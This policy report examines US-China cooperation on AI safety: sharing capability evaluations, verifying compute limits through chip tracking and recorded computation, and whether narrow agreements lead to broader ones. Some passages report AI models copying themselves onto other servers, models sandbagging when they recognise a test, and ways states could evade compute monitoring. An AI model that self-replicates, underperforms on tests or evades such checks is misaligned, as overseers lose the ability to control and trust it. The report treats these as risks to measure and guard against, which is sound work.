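The two countries could each run the same tests on their own models and exchange the results. They would have to agree on a precise procedure. Palisade's figure for GPT-5.4 is 33 percent if testers ignore the runs in which the model refused and 15 percent if they count them. Both figures are valid, but the higher one is closer to what a thief could do after removing the safeguards, and the lower one to what an ordinary customer would see. If only one of two governments with equally dangerous models counted refusals, it could conclude that the other's models were twice as dangerous as its own.

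The two teams could find such differences with little effort by first testing the same open-weight model and comparing results. If their results matched, each team would have some reason to trust the other's method on models that only the other could examine. To protect commercial secrets, they could report only whether a model fell below, near or above an agreed warning level. This approach would also suit Cai Cuihong of Fudan, who wants to exchange evaluation methods but rejects assessment rules written by Washington alone.

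The United States and China can test each other's public models without an agreement, and both already do. In July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability. The model scored 32.2 percent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Shanghai AI Lab has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

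American testers can examine Chinese models more closely than Chinese testers can examine American ones. They can download a Chinese open-weight model, study its parameters and remove its safeguards. Chinese testers can only send questions to American models on the companies' servers, and some American companies bar customers in China. A Chinese request for research access would therefore be reasonable, though Washington would worry about distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. The two governments could limit access to a named institute and a fixed number of questions.

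Publication can also do political damage. If American testers publish every weakness in a Chinese model while Congress is debating a ban on it, Chinese developers will treat them as opponents. Testers could reduce this risk by sending their findings to the developer first, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

The United States and China could jointly test unreleased models, since tests of public models may come too late. One of the OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face's servers was still unreleased, so no outside test of a public product could have given warning. Joint testing before release is the hardest step to accept, because the visiting testers would learn what a rival's next model can do and might see how the company protects it. American officials would also have to consult allies first, as the Center for American Progress points out.

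Beijing has not ruled out joint testing. A post linked to China's state broadcaster before the September talks mentioned "joint testing and possible regulation" of AI abilities that could cause serious harm. But The Straits Times reports that China has not proposed outside monitors inside its AI companies, although its standards allow developers to hire independent assessors. A more realistic arrangement would keep foreigners out of the laboratory and have each country's own institute run the agreed tests on unreleased models, telling the other side only if a model reached the warning level.

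### Who could run the tests

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, is the obvious American body for a shared assessment. It already tests some unreleased American models, but it can only make recommendations, so its results matter only if officials with more power act on them.

China has no exact equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. It has no known power to make a company hand over a model. Shanghai AI Lab, one of its members, has the most relevant published experience. The technical partners would therefore probably be CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab, with the association as host and China's internet regulator giving approval. Without that approval, the Chinese side could discuss methods but could not promise results from unreleased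 models.

The two countries also lack a common forum for this work. In November 2024, the United States helped found an international network of AI safety institutes with Britain, Japan, Singapore, the European Union and others, but China is not a member. The network has run joint tests in which several countries' institutes examine the same model and compare results. The United States and China would need to learn to do something very similar.

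Joining the network would give China access to that experience, but governments that also worry about Chinese espionage would have to agree. China's membership could also turn a technical group into another place for the two powers to argue. China could instead join a single exercise on an open-weight model, which everyone can already download. Singapore would be a natural host because it belongs to the network and has brought Chinese and Western scientists together before.

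### Whether testing spreads the danger

The strongest objection to sharing these tests is that a good test of a dangerous ability can also help produce it, so a shared replication test could give a rival's military hackers a useful start. To find out whether a model can replicate, testers have to help it do its best, so they write software that lets it use tools, divide the work and recover from mistakes. The same software would help someone who wanted the model to spread. Air and colleagues acknowledge that better software of this kind could make models more successful at both hacking and copying themselves. They also expect criminals and groups aligned with governments to want AI that spreads by itself.

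A company could also train its model on a replication test, just as RAND warned could happen with hacking tests. It might even teach replication by accident while training the model to manage large computer systems, which requires many of the same skills.

Supporters of testing reply that the abilities will spread anyway. Every Chinese model that completed Palisade's test is free to download, and the researchers used ordinary tools without adapting them. Refusing to test would not remove the ability from those models, and governments would learn about it later than criminals did. This argument is convincing for simple tests like Palisade's, but it is much weaker for a realistic test against well-defended networks, because few outsiders could build such a test.

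Testers can also choose what to share. Bucknall and colleagues rated evaluations as riskier to share than written procedures, so the two sides could agree on the steps to count, the number of attempts and the warning level, then each build its own servers and software. Their results would be less comparable, but neither would hand over a working tool. They could both test the same open-weight model to check how much comparability they had lost.

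Some tests carry less risk because they help defenders more than attackers. Shanghai AI Lab tests whether a model copies itself without being asked, which can expose bad judgement without making the model any better at hacking. Another useful test would measure how quickly data centre operators notice an unauthorised copy and shut it down. In Palisade's experiments each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically take ten days to discover an intruder, according to a 2024 industry figure that Air and colleagues cite. Operators in both countries need to close that gap, and neither country would lose much by telling the other how.

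## How each side could check that the other complies

The United States and China could make some agreements that would need little checking, but others would be worth little without it. A government that hides an AI accident takes a risk, because the victim may discover the truth. It risks much less by letting a machine choose military targets, since a strike looks the same from outside whether a person or a machine chose the target. Researchers have proposed many ways to check on AI development, from satellite images to recording devices attached to chips. Governments could use some of these now, but the methods that would reveal the most about how a company trained a model need years of further work.

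### What a breach would leave behind

| Commitment | Traces a breach might leave | How well the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious AI incidents | A victim, network records, employees who know | Partly, and after the fact |
| Make DNA screening mandatory | No law, or companies that fill suspicious orders | Easily for the law, less so for its enforcement |
| Keep dangerous models off the market | The model itself | Well for open-weight models, less well for others |
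| Keep training runs below a computing limit | Chips, buildings, power use, staff | Fairly well for large runs, if inspectors have access |
| Keep AI from attacking infrastructure | Damage, but rarely proof of who or what caused it | Poorly |
| Keep humans in charge of military decisions | Almost nothing | Hardly at all |

If both countries had a duty to report AI incidents, each could discover some that the other failed to report, because the effects of a serious accident can be noticed abroad. Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. But an accident that harms nobody outside the laboratory is harder to discover, because only a few employees may know about it.

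*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates how well governments could verify several kinds of agreement. It describes the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. Rules on computing in data centres go from unverifiable to verifiable over the same period. Weapons are harder to check because they move around, are used for secret work and could receive new software the day after an inspection, while a data centre stays in one place. Governments sometimes accept promises they can't check, as with the Biological Weapons Convention, but they are unlikely to give up a military advantage they value in return for such a promise.

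Most research on verification concerns data centres. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to check, because nobody can build frontier AI without it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that what a country declares about its computing is true and within the rules, and that the country has no large undeclared computing facilities.

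### Intelligence gathering

Each government can watch the other's AI industry without asking permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite images, infrared pictures that show heat from chips, electricity use, customs records and large payments for hardware as sources of evidence. Analysts would look for several signs together, such as a windowless building that has large cooling units and uses as much power as a town.

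Even public sources reveal a lot about where AI chips are and who owns them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by Epoch AI, which located 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million, about 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI looked only for large, visible sites, so an intelligence agency could probably find more. But hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, still have no known owner.

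A government that wanted to hide a data centre could build it underground, pump its heat into a lake, or put it inside a power station to disguise its electricity use. It could also buy the chips through shell companies. A satellite picture of a known data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Spies and hackers might find out, but Harack and colleagues doubt that spying and hacking could give a reliable, continuing view of everything a rival computes.

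Both countries already gather intelligence in these ways, and the country being observed doesn't have to open any of its sites. But a government may be unable to prove an accusation without revealing how it got the evidence. The same problem makes cyberattacks hard to attribute in public.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips over searching for secret buildings. Each country would declare how many AI chips it has and where they are. Inspectors would visit to count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. They would also monitor chip factories to make sure that every new chip was registered.

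The most advanced chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors. Inspectors would still need access to Chinese factories, because China also makes AI chips.

Arms control offers several models. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia to each carry out 18 inspections a year, mostly to count weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts numbered seals on nuclear material to show whether anyone has tampered with it. Members of the chemical weapons treaty can request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site.

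The main weakness of counting chips is that a country may have acquired some before the count and never declared them. A count also doesn't show what the declared chips are doing. Yet inspections could reveal a lot that has nothing to do with compliance. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on the lessons of arms control for AI, warns that monitors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

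*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. No AI agreement yet gives American or Chinese inspectors access to the other country's data centres.

Enforcing export controls could provide some practice in checking compliance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes live video tours in which an auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go. It also proposes asking buyers at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips. If a buyer had secretly resold 10 percent of its chips and the auditor asked for 20 chips, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one was missing (1 − 0.9²⁰). But IAPS found in July 2026 that the US export control agency was struggling to carry out even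 its existing checks because of a small budget and outdated technology.

### Recording what chips compute

To find out whether a data centre has trained a forbidden model, inspectors need a record of its work that the operator can't fake. The record could come from security features inside the chips, from devices that copy the data passing between them (network taps), or from sensors that measure things like electricity use. Harack and colleagues describe a system that would keep the contents of the record secret:

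1. A device in the data centre turns each piece of data into a short code, called a cryptographic commitment. The code doesn't reveal the data, but any later change to the data would produce a different code.
2. The operator later brings the original data and software to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
3. Computers there check that the codes match, test whether the work followed the rules, and release only the result.

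Power meters would help show whether a site's records were complete. If the site used enough electricity for 10,000 busy chips but its records covered the work of only 7,000, inspectors would ask about the rest.

A government could defeat this system by using undeclared chips, tampering with the devices, or inventing records that would pass a partial check. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around both the built-in features and the separate devices until researchers make substantial progress. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so neither country's officials would have much reason to trust a reporting function built into the other's chips. Separate devices, by contrast, can use older, simpler chips that the two countries could make together.

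Even short summaries of chip use could reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments or how often its equipment fails. Daley adds that a rival could store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. He wants the inspected country to be able to check exactly what a device collected, kept and passed on, but says nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

Only parts of such a system exist. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would record all traffic between a group of chips and the outside world. Amodo, which has a commercial interest in the field, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system on one rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such devices and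 publishes its results, including the failures. These experiments are useful, but a single rack is far smaller than a data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

Researchers give different estimates of how long the rest would take. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install separate devices in as little as several months of concentrated work, and could have a full system within a few years. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they examined need years of research before anyone can use them.

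### Testing models

The two countries can already test each other's public models, but a company could submit a tamer version for testing than the one it sells or uses. Scher and Thiergart propose confirming that both versions have the same software and trained parameters. Open-weight models mostly avoid the problem, because testers can download the same version as everyone else.

For other models, a feature called confidential computing lets approved software run on private data and release only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants could inspect the software together, then run it on private data from more than one of them. A tester could therefore keep its questions secret, which matters if they concern biological weapons or if the developer might train its model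 to pass. Leading chips already have this feature, but its designers built it for commercial use, and Harack would not rely on it to keep out American or Chinese state hackers.

A developer could also cheat by training a model to do badly on dangerous tasks when it recognises a test, and some models might do this without anyone intending it. Testing only released models would miss dangerous unreleased ones, such as one of the models that entered Hugging Face's servers.

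### Whistleblowers, interviews and evaluators inside companies

Employees may know about a hidden training run that no device has recorded. Wasil and colleagues suggest protecting and paying those who report one, as the US securities regulator does for financial crimes. Whistleblowers who report to the regulator can receive 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Three people who revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money together received $83 million after the bank agreed to a $415 million settlement in 2016. Since a government could stop its engineers from contacting foreign inspectors, the inspectors could also interview staff regularly in person.

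Secrecy and loyalty would defeat this method. In a made-up example where 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent. Employees of a secret military project would probably be less willing to talk than most. Harack and colleagues wouldn't make an agreement depend mainly on such reports, but they note that governments could set up a reporting programme fairly quickly.

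Interviews could also become a cover for spying, because an engineer who can describe a violation can also describe trade secrets. In either country, someone who told a foreign government about secret work could go to prison, so the two governments would have to legalize a narrow set of disclosures and protect the people who made them. California's SB 53 already protects whistleblowers at large AI developers, but not when they report to the Chinese government. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance both in the United States and abroad.

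The American non-profit METR has tried a more intrusive check, using close access to Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The company would surely be more careful with a Chinese inspector than with an American evaluator it had invited in. But the arrangement also shows that inspectors can see far more than they publish if both sides trust them.

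### How many chips a large training run needs

Suppose the two countries agreed to declare in advance any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and one decided to cheat. A modern AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in practice it might achieve 40 percent of that, partly because it spends time waiting for data.

- One chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.
- In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it does about 3.5 × 10²¹.
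- The run therefore needs about 29,000 chips (10²⁶ ÷ 3.5 × 10²¹).

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 chips of this kind. A site with 29,000 chips would need nearly three times as much power, so it would be hard to hide.

The cheating government could make the run less visible by using about 9,600 chips for 300 days, or by dividing the work between three sites for 100 days. Each site would use just under 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart expect cheats to divide the work, so they think inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. They also propose limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that the chips could still send answers to customers but couldn't exchange the much larger amounts of data needed for training.

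Chips are easier to hide than the building. Epoch AI attributed about 1.12 million chips to China without tracing them to particular companies, and the run would need less than 3 percent of those. A cheat might also be able to use declared chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing by purpose, to show how much went into making models more capable. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not stand up to determined cheating, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. For a company with 500,000 chips, a 6 percent error would equal the work of 30,000 chips, enough for the whole run.

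### When capable models need less computing

The larger problem is that a company may not need 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer. Under the agreement in the example, Anthropic could have trained those models without declaring them.

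backslashN, a user of the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring computing power (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user replied that the strongest models, such as Mythos, may have used more computing power. If so, a limit of 10²⁶ might still catch the best models, but it would miss others that are nearly as capable.

The two governments could lower the limit, but that would make cheating harder to detect. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only about 2,900 chips for 100 days and about 3 megawatts of power, as much as many ordinary buildings use. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as limits fall, the search for hidden chips fails first, while tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones can still work. A low limit would therefore require a nearly complete register of existing chips at the start. It would also bring many more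 companies under inspection.

Daley points out that a model can do more without further training if it has more computing time to work on each question. He still thinks large training runs are worth monitoring because they give some warning, but he regards them as a temporary guide to what a model can do.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan also wants shared measures, but thinks loss has drawbacks as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. It would also be harder to verify than a number of chips, because inspectors would have to test the model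 itself before its release.

### Whether verification has to come first

Some experts want reliable verification before the two countries agree to any serious limits. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes an "assurance dilemma", in which two rivals would both benefit from an agreement but neither can be sure the other will keep it. It quotes Vice-President JD Vance saying he did not know whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too. Harack and colleagues write that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War made more agreements possible, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

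This view is convincing for a pause or a limit on computing, because a country that complied alone could fall behind. But better technology wouldn't necessarily bring agreement closer. Daley describes how a government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home then use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. Even with better technology, governments would have to make a political choice about how much doubt to accept.

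In the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, negotiators discussed inspections because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They never settled the difference, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

That history supports starting with agreements that need little checking, such as incident notification. The parallel action that Sheehan favours needs no verification. But the history also shows the drawback of this approach, since both countries went on testing nuclear weapons underground for decades. If the United States and China agree only on what they can easily check, they will leave out most limits on their own military use of AI and probably on their most capable models.

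The United States and China can pursue verification research and an easier agreement at the same time. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western authors, called for more research and testing and discussed how to develop methods that both countries would trust. The two countries could begin with a small group of chips and an open-weight model, so that neither would have to reveal a secret model. Engineers from each country could try to cheat the same recording device. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods to verify a complete nuclear test ban, a pace that Daley thinks is far too slow for AI.

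## Whether narrow agreements lead to broader ones

Whether the two countries should start with agreements that need little checking depends on whether success there would make harder agreements, such as limits on frontier models, more likely or use up the political interest in them. Cold War arms control and the ozone treaties provide some evidence for both outcomes. On AI, new models and a general improvement in relations between the two governments explain more of the progress since 2024 than the earlier AI agreements do.

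### Why small steps might grow

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT), a process he described as "an arms race in reverse". He thought mistrust made rivals misread each other's proposals, so one of them should begin with a small conciliatory step, without waiting for a deal, and invite the other to respond. If the other side reciprocated, the next step could carry more risk. If not, the first country would have lost little, because Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger its security, as the Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* explains.

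Sheehan's parallel action, like GRIT, begins with measures that each country takes alone, but later measures depend on the other country's response only under GRIT. For example, Washington could publish some of its research on keeping models under control, then publish more only if Chinese laboratories did the same.

Another theory comes from the political scientist Ernst Haas, who studied how six European countries went from pooling their coal and steel industries in 1951 to creating a common market in 1957. He argued that cooperation in one field creates problems that governments can solve only by cooperating in neighbouring fields, an effect called spillover. An AI incident channel could work this way because officials can't run it without defining an incident, and a definition requires a common way of grading risks, which is easier with comparable tests.

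Some experts see spillover between AI and other subjects. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that concern about AI has already produced modest progress on nuclear risks, even while traditional arms control is failing. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. China Books Review suggests extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to AI-enabled biological threats. But spillover has a poor record where military power is at stake. In 1954, while the coal and steel community was working well, the French parliament rejected a plan for its six members to form a common army.

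Talks may also grow because officials get to know each other and their offices develop procedures and a reason to continue. This is part of the case Kelly and colleagues make for "a habit of talking". MacCarthy and Schonander think the US-China exchange could eventually become a global forum where specialist regulators keep in regular touch. But they want that forum to remain "rigidly non-regulatory", so they mainly have in mind more countries taking part, not stricter rules.

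### Why good compliance proves little

By the 1990s, several legal scholars and political scientists had noticed that governments keep most of their international agreements, even when nobody threatens to punish a breach. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, lack of capacity, or changed circumstances, and concluded that agreements could become more demanding without stronger enforcement.

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that a good record on easy treaties is weak evidence of how governments would behave under a demanding one. It gives the example of a school board member who has supported cuts to music budgets. She attends 15 concerts in her own district and 15 in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals don't matter, but her own orchestras may have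 switched to easier music. Governments also choose which treaties to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how much it changes what governments would otherwise have done. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on strategic missiles was shallow by this measure, because it froze land-based launchers at existing levels and let both sides improve their missiles. Its 1979 successor required cuts in launchers but allowed the total number of weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. The naval treaty the great powers signed in Washington in the 1920s was much deeper, and several of them broke it. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian cruiser were each 20 percent larger than announced.

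Trade agreements became deeper over time, but governments strengthened enforcement at the same time. Under the old rules, a country accused of breaking a trade agreement could block a ruling against it. Since the 1990s, retaliation has gone ahead unless every member objects. In a simple model by Downs and colleagues, the threat of two rounds of retaliation was enough to sustain a 5 percent tariff cut, but even the threat of endless retaliation could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

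### The argument as a repeated game

The same reasoning works in a simpler game where two governments decide each year whether to keep an agreement or cheat, and each scores points depending on the outcome.

| Outcome in one year | Shallow deal | Deeper deal |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep it | 3 each | 4 each |
| One cheats while the other keeps it | 5 for the cheat | 9 for the cheat |
| Both cheat | 1 each | 1 each |

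Each government values a point next year at a fraction *w* of a point today, and a point the year after at *w*². Both keep the agreement until one cheats, and after that neither cooperates again.

For the shallow deal, the calculation has three steps:

1. Keeping the agreement forever is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*).
2. Cheating brings 5 this year and 1 every year afterwards, which adds up to 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).
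3. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when 3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both sides by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least 1/2.

For the deeper deal, the same steps give 4 ≥ 9 − 8*w*, so *w* must be at least 5/8. The deeper deal is better for both governments, but the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In the first year, a government that cheats gains 2 extra points under the shallow deal and 5 under the deeper one.

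If two governments value a payoff next year at 0.55 of the same payoff this year, keeping the shallow deal is worth about 6.7 points to each and cheating about 6.2, so they could keep it for decades. Keeping the deeper deal is worth about 8.9 points and cheating about 10.2, so they would break it at once.

Keeping a shallow deal is still evidence of patience if the government had some temptation to break it. Suppose an observer at first considers every value of *w* between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance that a government is patient enough for the deeper deal is then 37.5 percent. Once the government has shown that it is patient enough for the shallow deal, the chance rises to 75 percent. But the observer learns nothing when a government keeps a promise it had nothing to gain by breaking. This is probably close to true of the promise not to let AI decide to use nuclear weapons.

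A narrow agreement can do more if it helps expose cheating sooner. If cheating stays hidden for two years instead of one, the required weights rise to about 0.71 for the shallow deal and 0.79 for the deeper one. An agreement to test inspection methods together could lower those weights by shortening that delay, which another statement of principle could not do. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) makes the related argument that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. She thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust.

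### The test ban of 1963

President John F. Kennedy came close to trying Osgood's strategy, and according to the Belfer Center he knew Osgood's book. In a speech on 10 June 1963, he called on Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced talks in Moscow aimed at a comprehensive nuclear test ban, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech. He also promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. Eight weeks later, American, Soviet and British ministers signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground.

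Over the following months, both superpowers announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for nuclear weapons, and small troop withdrawals in Central Europe. Russia Matters, a Harvard website on Russia policy, notes that they neither negotiated these steps in detail nor verified them. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called this "a policy of reciprocal example". A treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit followed, then the Non-Proliferation Treaty and talks on strategic weapons.

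This is the best historical case for GRIT, but the Cuban missile crisis had ended less than eight months before Kennedy's speech. The crisis had badly frightened both governments, and that fear alone could explain the treaty and the gestures. Many of the gestures also required little sacrifice, and the exchange began to stall that autumn.

The treaty may even have delayed a better one. To win the Senate's consent, Kennedy promised his military chiefs an active programme of underground testing, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A 1970 article in The New York Review of Books called disarmament negotiations a "theater of delusion" and the test ban the outstanding example. It argued that the talks on strategic weapons, which began in 1969, could and should have begun in 1963.

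Radioactive fallout had been a major reason for public opposition to testing, and underground tests produced far less of it. The historian Paul Boyer called his study of American attitudes between 1963 and 1980 *From Activism to Apathy*. The treaty probably contributed to this decline in activism, though the Vietnam War also gave protesters a more urgent cause. Whether easing public pressure did any harm depends on what else was possible. Daley points out that the two sides disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language as well as the number of inspections, so the alternative in 1963 may have been no treaty.

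McGuire's *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, explains the later agreements differently. It argues that the superpowers limited strategic weapons only when they were roughly equal or after one of them had concluded that it could not win. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is an example of the second case. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under it and the United States 846, because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had decided that his country could no longer afford the race. On this account, the treaty owed more to a change in what Moscow thought it could win than to the 24 years of smaller agreements before it.

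### Navies that kept talking, and armed forces that stopped

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely and sometimes collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which required captains to keep their distance, use agreed signals and avoid simulating attacks, for example by aiming guns at the other side's ships. Naval officers also met nearly every year to review recent incidents, mostly out of public view.

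The agreement worked well. Dangerous incidents became less common, and the meetings continued despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983. Britain and other countries later signed similar agreements with Moscow, and in 1989 the superpowers agreed on comparable rules for all their armed forces. But the 1972 agreement never led to limits on the size of either navy or on where its ships could sail. It didn't settle legal disputes either, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

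The US-China maritime agreement of 1998 has not gained the same protection from politics. China cancelled meetings under the agreement over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and they resumed only after Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023. This is probably because China has less need for such rules than the Soviet Union did. American and Soviet ships followed each other in many seas, so both navies needed the rules. China's main complaint is that American ships and aircraft operate near its coast at all, and rules that make those operations safer also make them easier to continue.

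In their *Foreign Affairs* essay of April 2026, Knight and Singer call for a conversation about AI "divorced from the ups and downs" of the wider relationship. They cite two precedents, American help with Soviet nuclear safety and the safety standards that Boeing and Airbus share while competing. Both show that rivals can cooperate on safety for a long time, but neither led the rivals to limit their competition. Knight and Singer don't claim that sharing AI safety methods would lead the United States and China to limit theirs.

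### How the ozone treaties deepened

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and exchange information but set no limits on CFCs. Two and a half years later, in Montreal, they agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely, and countries have since stopped using almost all the chemicals the Montreal treaty covers.

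The move from the Vienna meeting to the Montreal treaty fits the case for gradual agreement well, but other factors may also have helped. Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supported international limits from 1986 and was working on substitutes. Members of the Montreal treaty also agreed not to buy CFCs from countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join.

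Downs and colleagues count the Montreal treaty as shallow, because most of the early cuts came before governments had ratified it. They cite research suggesting that it mainly formalized what polluters were already willing to do. That judgement is fair for 1987 but harder to apply to the later phase-out, because nobody knows how quickly countries would have given up the chemicals without trade penalties or the fund that helped poorer members pay. The Vienna convention had already brought governments and scientists together when the alarming evidence arrived, which probably helped them agree on limits little more than two years later.

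### Whether AI meets the conditions

| Case | What helped or hindered it | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | A recent crisis; banned tests were easy to detect | Further treaties, but underground tests continued for decades |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Equal danger to both navies; regular private meetings | Other countries and services adopted similar rules, but nobody limited the fleets |
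| Ozone, 1985 and 1987 | New evidence, affordable substitutes, trade penalties | An almost complete phase-out |
| US-China military talks | Unequal benefits; disputes over Taiwan | Repeated suspensions |

New AI models appear every few months, so governments regularly get fresh evidence of danger, as they did with the ozone hole. Nuclear arms control mostly lacked this advantage. But this pace also makes it harder for rules to last. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, observe that frontier laboratories can change global security faster than governments can design regulations. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, warns that if the two countries focus only on what they can agree today, they may lock themselves into policies that soon become obsolete. Reviewing an agreement every six months would reduce that risk.

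Speed also leads governments to give the future less weight. Daley thinks two rivals would agree to warn each other of large training runs if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. If a lead could become decisive, the country in front would have little reason to take part. In the repeated game, if a government values next year at 0.9 of this year but sees a 40 percent chance that one side will win permanently before then, its effective weight on next year is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. That is enough to sustain the shallow deal but not the deeper one.

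Private companies develop nearly all frontier models, just as private companies made CFCs. DuPont could support limits on CFCs because it expected to sell substitutes. An AI company has no harmless product that would earn as much as a more capable model. Some American developers have still asked for a slower pace, which is more than most CFC producers did at first, but they want their competitors to slow down with them.

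Military value is the largest obstacle. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and notes that China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to seize the "commanding heights" of science and technology. *MAD problem* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma, in which countries need models more for wealth and power as the models become more capable, but the risks also grow. In the paper's game, better models raise both the benefit of restraint and the reward for cheating, so whether an agreement becomes easier to keep depends only on how much each rises.

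McGuire also argues from history that the timing is wrong. He estimates that American laboratories are six months to a year ahead and says China still believes it can overtake them, so he wants to widen the lead first. But his examples include more agreements between equals than agreements in which one side had conceded the race, so they support waiting for China to catch up at least as strongly as they support holding it back. The Quincy Institute adds that although the superpowers reached some agreements during active conflicts, China usually stayed out of their agreements. Beijing therefore has less experience with this kind of bargaining than Moscow had.

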